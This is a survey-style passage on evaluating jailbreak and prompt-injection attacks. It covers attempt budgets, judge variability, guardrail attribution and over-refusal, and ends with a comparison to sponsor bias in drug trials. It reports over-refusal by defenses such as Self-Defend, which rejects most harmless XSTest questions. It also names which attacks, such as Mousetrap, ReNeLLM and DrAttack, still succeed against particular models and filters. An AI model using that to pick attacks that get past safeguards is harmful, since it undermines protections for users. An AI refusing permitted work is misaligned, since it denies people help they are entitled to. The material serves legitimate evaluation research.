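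The success rate per attempt can be more useful for prompt injection, because an attacker may get only one chance to fool each person's agent but can send the same email to thousands of people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which this rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate means about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts. But as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed, the rate per attempt doesn't show whether the successes covered most of the attackers' goals or only a few.

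A single paper sometimes counts attempts in more than one way. Franco reports an ASR of 8.5% for an adaptive search against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.17% for fixed disguises such as ciphers. Each search counts as one attempt no matter how many prompts it tries, while six disguises of the same request count as six attempts. If the disguises' 80 successes were all on different requests, the disguises worked on about 1% of the 7,826 requests. The search may therefore have been about eight times as successful per request, rather than the fifty times obtained by comparing the two ASRs.

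One simple improvement is to put the budget in the name of the measure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses ARR@k, the share of test scenarios in which the first k adaptive attempts all fail. Better still, a paper can report a curve of success against budget, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. For attacks that don't adapt, this requires no new experiments. If a researcher has stored M responses to a request and k of them are successes, Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success as

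1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 responses, for instance, the chance of success within ten attempts is 19%. A paper that gave its attack 392 attempts could use this to estimate its success with one, and readers could then compare it with a rival that had only one.

### Whether repeated tests give the same rate

Some researchers repeat attempts for the opposite reason, to rule out lucky successes. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if a judge finds it harmful in all k checks. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points, depending on the attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so the judge's inconsistent verdicts had caused it.

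A reader could easily confuse this measure with the usual one, since both might appear in a paper as "ten attempts". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the chance of at least one success in ten is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. The first figure matters to someone who wants a single harmful answer, while the second matters more to someone who wants a jailbreak that works every time.

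Even without an attack, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the overall verdict for its request 92.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement was over requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what the model should do.

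Even with 92.5% agreement, the overall verdict can hide a risk. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the usual verdict is a refusal, but a user who keeps asking will probably get an answer.

A benchmark's total can stay steady while individual verdicts change, because the changes partly cancel out. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 tests of an agent three times and found a fairly stable overall attack success rate. The number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of 30 categories. This is weak evidence that category results are stable, since there were only two tests per category on average.

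Success rates also vary between versions of the same attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested many versions of two attacks on 100 requests. They recommend that papers report the average and highest success rates across versions, along with the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds.

| Attack and model | Versions | Average ASR | Best version | At least one version succeeds |
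|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The average is hard to interpret because it depends on how many poor versions the researchers include, and an attacker has no reason to use those. The last column is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. Maple and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to different versions working on different requests. But trying all 36 versions also gives the attacker 36 attempts at each request, so some of the gap may come from retrying. Researchers could measure the effect of retrying by running the best version 36 times on each request.

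## Refusals credited to a guardrail that the model produced

An attack success rate can be accurate and still make a guardrail look more effective than it is. A guardrail usually screens requests for a model that already refuses many harmful ones. When the combined system refuses, either the guardrail blocked the request or the model declined it, and papers usually report only the total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and found that the same guardrail could account for almost none or almost all of the refusals, depending on what the test allowed it to read.

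### Separating blocks from the model's own refusals

The separation requires no new experiments. When a guardrail blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never passes the request to the model. Each stored response is therefore either a block or the model's own answer. Zhang and colleagues counted the blocks by looking for exact copies of the fixed message, then used a judge to find refusals among the remaining responses. With B blocks and M refusals by the model,

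guardrail's share = B / (B + M).

Outsiders have more trouble telling which component refused, because they don't know the guardrail's fixed message. Hackett and Garraghan, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, had to infer the source from clues such as response times and writing style. Researchers who run the guardrail themselves can identify the source exactly without extra work, but they tend to publish only the total number of refusals.

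The main test used WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, with two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each figure in the table is per 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
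| The undisguised request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, the harmful requests were in plain language but presented as images, which WildGuard can't read. It blocked none of them, although it had blocked all 100 when they were given as text. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in images, so it was not judging these inputs.

The total number of refusals can hide whether the guardrail or the model produced them. On InternVL3, the system refused 91 of the 100 image requests with WildGuard and all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL, which, unlike WildGuard, reads images. WildGuard produced none of the 91 refusals, while GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100. The difference was obvious on Pixtral, which refuses much less by itself. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

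The second and third settings used requests that the attacker had disguised in one of two ways. In the second, WildGuard received the disguised request, as it would in real use, and produced fewer than half of the refusals. In the third, the model still received the disguised request, but WildGuard received the plain version from the benchmark, which no deployed guardrail would have. Attack success was 1% in the third setting, compared with between 25% and 48% in the second. A reader who saw only the 1% would conclude that WildGuard was excellent at detecting disguised requests.

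Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the data, which made it easier to find a pattern by chance. They then wrote down predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model, guardrail and setting, and the predictions held. A full repeat of the disguised-request tests again gave 28 to 30 blocks in the realistic setting and 98 in the other.

### A benefit of 63 points that fell to 3

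The same mistake can make a defense with little or no measurable effect look powerful. ECSO is a defense for models that accept images. The model answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image in words and writes a new answer from the description, without seeing the image. Each step after the first includes a copy of the user's request, and the tester decides whether to disguise that copy.

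ECSO does nothing without an image, so Zhang and colleagues measured its benefit by attaching an unrelated image to each request. With one type of disguise on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO's later steps contained the undisguised request. When they contained the disguised request, attack success fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a 13-point drop to a 7-point rise).

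They had collected the two results on different days, so they reran both versions in a single campaign. This time the benefit in the realistic test was 11 points, still not significant. This was also the most extreme of seven combinations of model and disguise. ECSO kept a significant benefit of 15 to 27 points in three of them, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 it did slightly better in the realistic test.

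Zhang and colleagues predicted that the undisguised request helped mainly by making the harm check more accurate. They tested this on the two open models by supplying the undisguised request to one step at a time. Supplying it to the harm check changed attack success by at most 4 points. Supplying it to the step that writes the new answer reduced attack success by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other, but only for one of the two disguises. In those cases the test had replaced the attack with a plain request before the model wrote its final answer, so it no longer measured how the system handled the attack.

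SemanticSmooth is one defense that is not vulnerable to this error. It rewords the incoming text in several ways and chooses among the resulting answers by majority vote. Against one disguise on InternVL3, it reduced attack success from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version of the request the test supplied to the vote. The rewording always started from the disguised text, so the model never answered the plain request.

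### How evaluation code allows the error

Zhang and colleagues blame the structure of the code more than carelessness. The reference implementation builds every step of the defense from a single request field, so it cannot store both the text the attacker sent and the different text listed in the benchmark. A researcher who copies the code faithfully may supply the undisguised request without noticing.

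The audit also covered released code from four other evaluation projects and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text side by side without labeling them. One project stores the plain request but never uses it. Another has a defense that reads only the model's output, so the error cannot occur there, and a third keeps the two texts separate and documents the difference. The audit did not find any published result that the error had inflated. The only confirmed case is the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured themselves, so it is unknown how often the error occurs.

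Stronger attacks exposed the inflated claims for image classifiers and for the language model defenses retested in 2025, but they would not expose this error. If a guardrail is given the benchmark's plain request instead of the disguised prompt, its verdict does not depend on the disguise. WildGuard would block the same 98 requests in 100 whether the attacker was a beginner or an expert. An automated search could use all its attempts revising text that the guardrail never receives, and its failure would look like further evidence of robustness.

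Guidance on adaptive testing, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, limits what testers may hide from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers also need a limit on what they may give the defense. Readers could check what a defense was given if papers stated which text each part of it received, but published configurations generally omit this.

### Blocked requests and prevented harm

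A guardrail with a 99% share of the refusals has not necessarily prevented much harm, and Zhang and colleagues are explicit that the share only divides up refusals. Some of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. Let u be the number of blocked requests that the model would otherwise have answered harmfully. If the guardrail leaves all other answers unchanged, then

successful attacks with the guardrail = successful attacks without it − u.

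The value of u can range from zero to B, the total number of blocks. When the harmful requests were sent as undisguised text, WildGuard blocked all 100 on both InternVL3 and Pixtral. Without a guardrail, 5% of these attacks had succeeded against InternVL3 and 45% against Pixtral, so blocking all 100 requests prevented 5 successful attacks on the first model and 45 on the second.

Estimating u requires running the same attacks without the guardrail. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that jailbreaks against Claude succeeded 86% of the time without guardrails and 4.4% with them. The model alone stopped 14% of the attempts, so the guardrails account for most of the final result.

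Ranking two filters by how many attacks they block can put them in the wrong order. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sent 800 attack prompts to Llama 2 7B through several safeguards. One filter, which monitors the model's internal activity, blocked 514 of them, but most of those would have failed without it. The pattern of successes and failures was therefore nearly the same as with no filter (a correlation of 0.965). A filter that looks for unusual text blocked only 295 but stopped more attacks that would have worked, and its correlation was 0.520.

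### Refusing harmless requests

A defense can also lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. A system that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, and many evaluations would not penalize it. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks and found that 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. They warn that a defense can score as robust by always giving safe but uninformative answers.

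When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards on Llama 2, none of 300 attacks succeeded, but the system also refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama 2 is unusually cautious and refused many of those requests without any safeguards, so the results for Vicuna-7B, a more permissive model, are more informative.

| Protection on Vicuna-7B | Attack success | Harmless requests refused, matched set | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench |
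|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The matched set contains harmless counterparts to the test's harmful requests. OR-Bench is a public collection designed to reveal over-refusal. Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced attack success by less than one percentage point, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The added safeguards also more than tripled refusals on the matched set.

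Testing each safeguard alone would have underestimated how often the combined system refuses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the safeguards separately on the matched set, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the 100 requests. The combined system refused those 60 and another 23. Two of the safeguards change the text the model receives, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

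The model may also have produced some of these refusals. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to harmless requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79% of them with no defense and 81% with ECSO, so ECSO added only two points. SAGE, the self-checking defense mentioned earlier, had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless text requests from 11% to 91%.

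Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven defenses on six open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was usually the best at stopping unsafe requests. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the share of unsafe requests the model accepted from 28% to 1%. But complete refusals of harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, taken from the XSTest set, rose from 0.4% to 80.8%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55% to 1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, complete refusals on XSTest rose less, from 4.8% to 17.2%, while acceptance of unsafe requests fell from 7.5% to 1.5%.

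A defense can make a model much less useful while barely making it safer. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability reduced Mistral's acceptance of unsafe requests only from 28% to 27.5%, while complete refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 2% to 43%. Accuracy on mathematics did not change, so researchers who tested only such tasks would have missed the problem. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* says this type of filter is often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, which is hard to reconcile with its own refusal figures.

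### Which harmless requests to test

Over-refusal rates, like attack success rates, depend heavily on the requests used. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested three guardrails on ordinary harmless requests and on difficult ones, which OR-Bench had selected as especially likely to trigger a refusal. These are the numbers each guardrail blocked out of 100.

| Guardrail | Harmful | Ordinary harmless | Difficult harmless |
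|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 14 | 76 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |

A paper could accurately report that WildGuard blocks either 13% or 78% of harmless requests. Developers can also get a low figure by testing on academic tasks, which rarely sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two defenses, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding tasks but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

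Even refusal rates measured on the same collection can differ widely. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench requests, or 2.2%, while the rate for the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study was 35%. The 35% includes every request that went unanswered, and Vicuna refused 16% without the guard model. The guard model in that study also screened both requests and answers, and the two studies used different samples. The rates therefore do not contradict each other, but neither is simply a guardrail's "over-refusal rate".

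Low false positive rates need the same scrutiny. In *HE-Guardrail*, two other filters wrongly rejected only one and three of 1,805 harmless requests, but they also caught fewer attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation system on one set of harmless requests. A different set could change both the rates and how the systems rank.

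Real traffic gives the best estimate of what most users experience. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, down from 0.38%. But most real requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, so the rate could be much higher for people such as chemists or security researchers.

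Small differences in these rates matter because harmful requests are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A guardrail that refuses 2.2% of harmless requests will wrongly refuse about 2,200, so even if it catches every harmful one, more than 95% of its refusals will be mistakes. At a rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly refuse about 50.

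## Published attacks and defenses run under one protocol

Researchers can resolve conflicting results by rerunning the published attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, each testing 11 to 30 attacks. Most published attack success rates held up when the conditions matched. But an attack's success rate varied greatly across models and defenses, and two of the comparisons contradicted each other.

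### Whether attack results reproduce

Exaggeration in attack papers would explain much of their conflict with defense papers. To test for it, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent turned each paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack with the same requests and target model as in its paper and, where practical, the same judge.

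The published rates averaged 84.0% and the rebuilt attacks averaged 84.3%, a difference of 0.26 percentage points. Individual attacks differed more, ranging from 16 points below their published rates to 20 points above. The mean absolute gap, in which overshoots and undershoots do not cancel out, was 5.7 points.

The procedure raised the average. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, a second AI system looked for errors and tried again, and the software kept the new version only if it did at least as well. Six attacks got this second attempt, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. The four attacks that beat their published rates by more than 10 points got no such check. Without the second attempts, the average difference would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small.

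Some rebuilt attacks may have exceeded their published success rates because the attack itself changed. One succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% in its paper, and Fang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to stronger retries. More retries can amount to a larger attempt budget.

Reproduced attacks succeeded much more often when they were built with the original code. Fang and colleagues built five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. One attack, GTA, gained 48.6 points. Among all 30 attacks, the eight with no usable public code fell 4.5 points short of their published rates on average, while the other 22 exceeded theirs by 2 points.

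GTA's attack success rate (ASR) also depended on which AI model wrote the attack's plan, and fell from 100% to 46% when a different model wrote it. A low ASR in a defense paper can therefore mean that the defense's developers built the attack badly, even if they followed a public description of it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its developers could not reproduce some published rates. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer target models, and the poor transfer of attacks tuned to one model. This is consistent with the results of *Jailbreak Foundry*, which kept those conditions as close to the originals as it could. However, matching the original conditions tests only reliability. If a paper's judge counted useless answers as successes, a faithful reproduction will too.

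### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues next ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the only judge. Of the 30 published rates, 28 came from tests on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the original papers contained little evidence about other models.

| Model | Average success of the 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
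| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.1% |

The TAP attack had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o but never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Another attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, had a published success rate of 92% on GPT-4o and succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1, but it never worked on gpt-oss-120b.

Half of the 30 attacks had a 0% success rate on gpt-oss-120b, so a developer who tested only those would have reported perfect robustness. But the Mousetrap attack succeeded 82% of the time, so the model's worst-case rate is at least 82%. The average is 9.1% mainly because the set contains so many ineffective attacks.

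The results are better for comparing models than for comparing attacks. Every model faced the same 30 attacks, but each attack kept the attempt budget from its own paper, and some used far more text per request than others.

### Attacks and defenses in one table

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models and then added eight defenses. Many of the 160 requests they used were not clearly harmful. The most successful attack, LAA, had a 100% success rate on three models, including DeepSeek-V3, and averaged 87% across all nine. When Meta's PromptGuard filter was added, LAA's average fell to 0%.

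| Attack | No defense | PromptGuard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 65% | 38% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 64% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 63% | 41% | 36% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 9% | 17% | 2% |

(The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable.)

The attack that worked best without defenses was among the least effective with all eight defenses, while DrAttack rose from sixth place to first. Separate papers on LAA and PromptGuard could both report nearly perfect results, and both would be accurate about what they tested.

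Chu and colleagues attribute LAA's collapse to its reliance on a known human-written template, which a filter can learn to recognize. PAIR and TAP generate more varied and natural text. The paper suggests giving template-based attacks lower priority in future research. That seems premature, because an attacker can change a template once a filter recognizes it, and the 2025 retest of twelve defenses included adaptive attacks that got past PromptGuard.

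The success rates of 16% to 36% that remain under all eight defenses are also hard to interpret. The requests succeeded 42% of the time with no attack and no defense, largely because many were borderline. The comparison of defenses doesn't include requests sent without an attack, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining success the attacks caused.

A larger comparison, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), ran 19 attacks against 29 defenses on one model, Vicuna-7B. With the RA-LLM defense, ASR was 1% for the SCAV attack, 52% for the LAA attack, and 13% on average across all 19 attacks. RA-LLM therefore looks strong or weak depending on which figure a paper reports.

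Each of the 29 defenses in the study held at least one attack to a success rate of 8% or less and let at least one other succeed 43% of the time or more. Some of the low rates reflect weak attacks, one of which succeeded only 11% of the time with no defense. But RA-LLM reduced SCAV's success rate from 69% to 1%, so that low rate reflects a real effect of the defense.

### Two benchmarks that disagree about one filter

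Both studies tested PromptGuard against six of the same attacks. The first two columns of figures below come from Chu and colleagues and are averages over the models they tested. The last two come from Chen and colleagues and cover only Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | Several models, no filter | Several models, PromptGuard | Vicuna-7B, no filter | Vicuna-7B, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 72% | 69% |
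| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| GPTFuzz | 58% | 1% | 72% | 23% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 25% | 11% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 74% | 1% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 58% | 2% |

The studies roughly agree about GCG, but their results for LAA and PAIR are nearly opposite. PromptGuard stopped LAA and barely affected PAIR in the first study, and did the reverse in the second.

The choice of models cannot explain the conflict over LAA. Vicuna-7B was one of the nine models in the first study, and a rate of 69% on that model alone would have raised the average to about 8%. The studies also used different requests and judges, and they may have built the attacks differently or set different filter thresholds. The published results do not show which of these differences mattered.

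Later evidence favors the first study on LAA. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested a fixed version of the same attack on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 with a newer version of the filter, and it never succeeded. The *TeleAI-Safety* figures also warrant caution. Its rates for undefended Vicuna-7B match the averages of 19 judges, whose rates for PAIR ranged from 2% to 98%. The success rate reported for one attack against a perplexity filter is 33% in the paper's discussion but 55% in its table.

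Each benchmark applied one protocol to all the attacks, so its results looked comparable. Nothing in either benchmark would have shown a reader that the other's results led to the opposite conclusion about LAA and PAIR.

### Equal attempt budgets

Luo and Han control more of the conditions than the earlier comparisons do. In their tests, the attacker can only send single prompts and read the model's replies. Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries, all attacks use the same 100 requests, and HarmBench's judge scores everything. Plain requests get the same number of queries as the attacks, which shows how much retrying achieves by itself.

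On Vicuna-7B, plain requests succeeded on 98% of the set with 80 queries per request. Four attacks that use a language model to write their prompts succeeded on only 70% to 91% with the same budget. On Llama 2, plain requests succeeded on 9%, while the four attacks succeeded on 34% to 81%. Vicuna-7B is therefore a poor model for showing that a new attack works, although researchers still often use it.

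Luo and Han then tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination. No defense was best against every attack. Prompt Guard 2, the newer version of Meta's filter, stopped LAA completely but had no effect on an attack called ReNeLLM, which succeeded for 94% of requests to one model and 96% to the other.

Combinations of defenses did much better. One used two filters on the incoming text, a safety reminder in the prompt and three filters on the conversation after the model had answered. It reduced the success rates of five attacks by 97.4% on average, and no attack succeeded on more than 7% of requests. It also lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2%. On two newer models and a different set of harmful requests, the combination reduced success rates by 100% and 96.3%, but it wrongly rejected about 8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Without defenses, neither model rejected any.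 Reporting these drawbacks improves on the usual practice, noted by Xu and colleagues, of reporting only success rates.

The weak point is how Luo and Han chose the five attacks. They picked the ones that worked best on undefended models, but *JailbreakRadar* shows that this order can reverse once a filter is in place. LAA made the final five but failed against the filter. TAP was left out, although it had been among the attacks that PromptGuard affected least in the earlier study. The selection did not always favor the defenses, since ReNeLLM, which represented TAP's group, easily got through Prompt Guard 2.

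Luo and Han acknowledge the problem but argue that picking attacks known to beat particular defenses would look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defense would take too many resources. Their argument is reasonable for ranking defenses fairly but less convincing for estimating safety, because a real attacker will look for whichever attack beats the defense in use. The tests on newer models used the same five attacks, so they do not show how the combination would fare against others.

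Part of the measured reductions could also come from the judge, if its errors differ between undefended and defended models. It agreed with Luo and Han's labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones, in a sample that included many doubtful cases.

The study is also limited because it mostly avoided the strongest commercial models. In trial runs, the attacks almost never worked on them, so a defense could have lowered the success rate only slightly. Testing with published attacks can't show whether such a model is safe in general or only resists attacks its developers already know about.

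### A safety standard from outside jailbreak research

In most jailbreak studies, the researchers who test the attacks also decide what counts as harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* instead takes its definition from AILuminate, a separate safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It tests eight open models, chosen mainly by number of downloads, with 264 requests and eleven attacks. Each request goes to each model both unchanged and in disguised forms. The main score is

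resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack.

Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The much higher 84% average in the papers that *Jailbreak Foundry* reproduced measures something different. Attack papers usually report how often one attack works on a model it suits, sometimes after many attempts. The MLCommons figure averages over all responses, including those to attacks that do not work on a particular model.

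Comparing attacked and plain requests removes one kind of judge error. Using the earlier formula for a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), and writing a₀ and a₁ for the true rates of unsafe responses without and with an attack,

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₀).

The false positives that inflate both rates cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. But this holds only if the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, and attacks often produce unusual responses that are harder to judge. The MLCommons judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, and their error rate was above the target.

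The 11.08% depends partly on how MLCommons selected the requests, so it does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. From a pool of about 12,000, MLCommons kept the requests that had produced unsafe responses from at least two of twelve models, then favored those that most models had handled safely. This suits the benchmark's purpose because it leaves room for an attack to increase unsafe responses.

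The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Chu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in two Llama 3 models, where the plain requests succeeded 39% of the time but a well-known human-written jailbreak never did.

One explanation is that these models recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. If so, they may also refuse harmless requests in that style, and a negative gap would partly measure over-refusal. MLCommons also suggests that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judges made mistakes. The gap alone does not show which of these explanations apply.

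MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train models to resist that particular set. It also shows each model's results for individual types of attack and harm only to authorized reviewers, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. This makes the benchmark harder to game, but other readers see only an average, so they can't identify the most successful attack on each model or estimate the worst case.

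### What a shared protocol can settle

A shared protocol mainly addresses conceptual coherence, the first of the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing rates. If two filters are tested with the same attack, requests, judge and attempt budget, a large difference between their rates is probably due to the filters. This is enough to show, for example, that PromptGuard stops LAA in a test where a perplexity filter does nothing against it. It can also show that an attack with a published success rate of 94% fails on a newer model.

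The second condition, measurement validity, depends on how well the requests, judge and attacks were chosen, and using the same ones for every system does not improve them. A judge that counts a translated request as a harmful answer may do so for every system in the table. The choice of attacks matters just as much. The best combination of defenses in *CASCADE* held every attack to a success rate of 7% or less, while DrAttack succeeded 36% of the time against the eight defenses in *JailbreakRadar*. The defenses were different, and *CASCADE* did not include DrAttack, so these results do not show whether its combination is safer or just faced easier attacks.

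## Drug trials in which the sponsor's drug wins

Researchers can use the same measuring instrument and still publish opposite conclusions. Trials of antipsychotics, the main drugs for schizophrenia, usually measure symptoms with one of a few standard rating scales. Yet when companies paid for trials comparing two of these drugs, the sponsor's drug nearly always came out ahead. One of the psychiatrists who documented this pattern later led a team that pooled the trials' measurements, and most of the contradictions disappeared.

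### Thirty abstracts with the drug names hidden

In the 1990s, drug companies introduced a second generation of antipsychotics and then tested them against one another. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them company-funded. They took 30 abstracts from the company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favored. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed.

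According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments*, Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and all five favored olanzapine. Janssen's trials of the same two drugs mostly favored risperidone. A company might only pay for trials it expects to win, which could explain why the maker of the better drug usually wins, but not why the winner changes with the sponsor.

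The two physicians agreed on the favored drug every time, so their ratings were reliable, but they were rating how the abstracts presented the results, not how well the drugs worked. Heres and colleagues' six-point scale had no neutral score, so the physicians had to pick a favored drug even when an abstract described the two as about equal. The 90% is therefore a good estimate of how often the abstracts favored the sponsor's drug. It does not mean that the sponsor's drug reduced symptoms significantly more in 90% of trials.

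### How a trial could favor its sponsor

Two members of the team also read the full reports for anything that could have helped the sponsor's drug, and some of the clearest examples involved doses. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Some competitors still allowed up to 12 mg in their trials, while trials by risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg. Trials against olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose. GCG was at a similar disadvantage in the jailbreak comparison that allowed it far fewer responses than Generation Exploitation.

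The choice of patients could also affect the results. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it, so some patients may already have tried it without success and would probably do badly on it again. Reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

Other trials set a low standard for calling two drugs equivalent. In a noninferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Let I_new and I_old be the average improvements with each drug. The new drug passes if

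the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for I_new / I_old is above a chosen margin.

Heres and colleagues found two trials with a margin of just over 60% of the existing drug's improvement. If the existing drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the new drug could pass with data compatible with an improvement of little more than 12 points.

Researchers could also choose which results to emphasize. When patients drop out of a trial, researchers can analyze only the data from those who remain, or they can carry forward the last score of those who left. Some reports detailed only the analysis that suited the sponsor. One abstract reported a significant difference in movement problems that favored the sponsor's drug, but gave no significance levels for the side effects that counted against it.

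Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof any of these features changed a result. Proof would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. Their search was also one-sided, because the two readers knew who had paid for each trial and looked only for features that would help the sponsor.

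### One outcome fixed in advance

Stefan Leucht, a member of that team, then led a study that ignored the abstracts' conclusions and compared numerical results. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht et al., 2009) combined 78 trials with 13,558 participants. Companies were the main sponsors of 49 of the trials. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was the change in total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which clinicians use to rate "positive" symptoms, such as hallucinations, and "negative" ones, such as loss of motivation. At least three reviewers extracted the data independently, and the team asked companies and researchers for missing figures.

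These are the significant differences among five of the nine drugs. For comparison, second-generation drugs beat a placebo by about 10 points on average.

| More effective drug | Less effective drug | Participants | Difference in PANSS points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | Risperidone | 2,404 | 1.9 |
| Olanzapine | Quetiapine | 1,449 | 3.7 |
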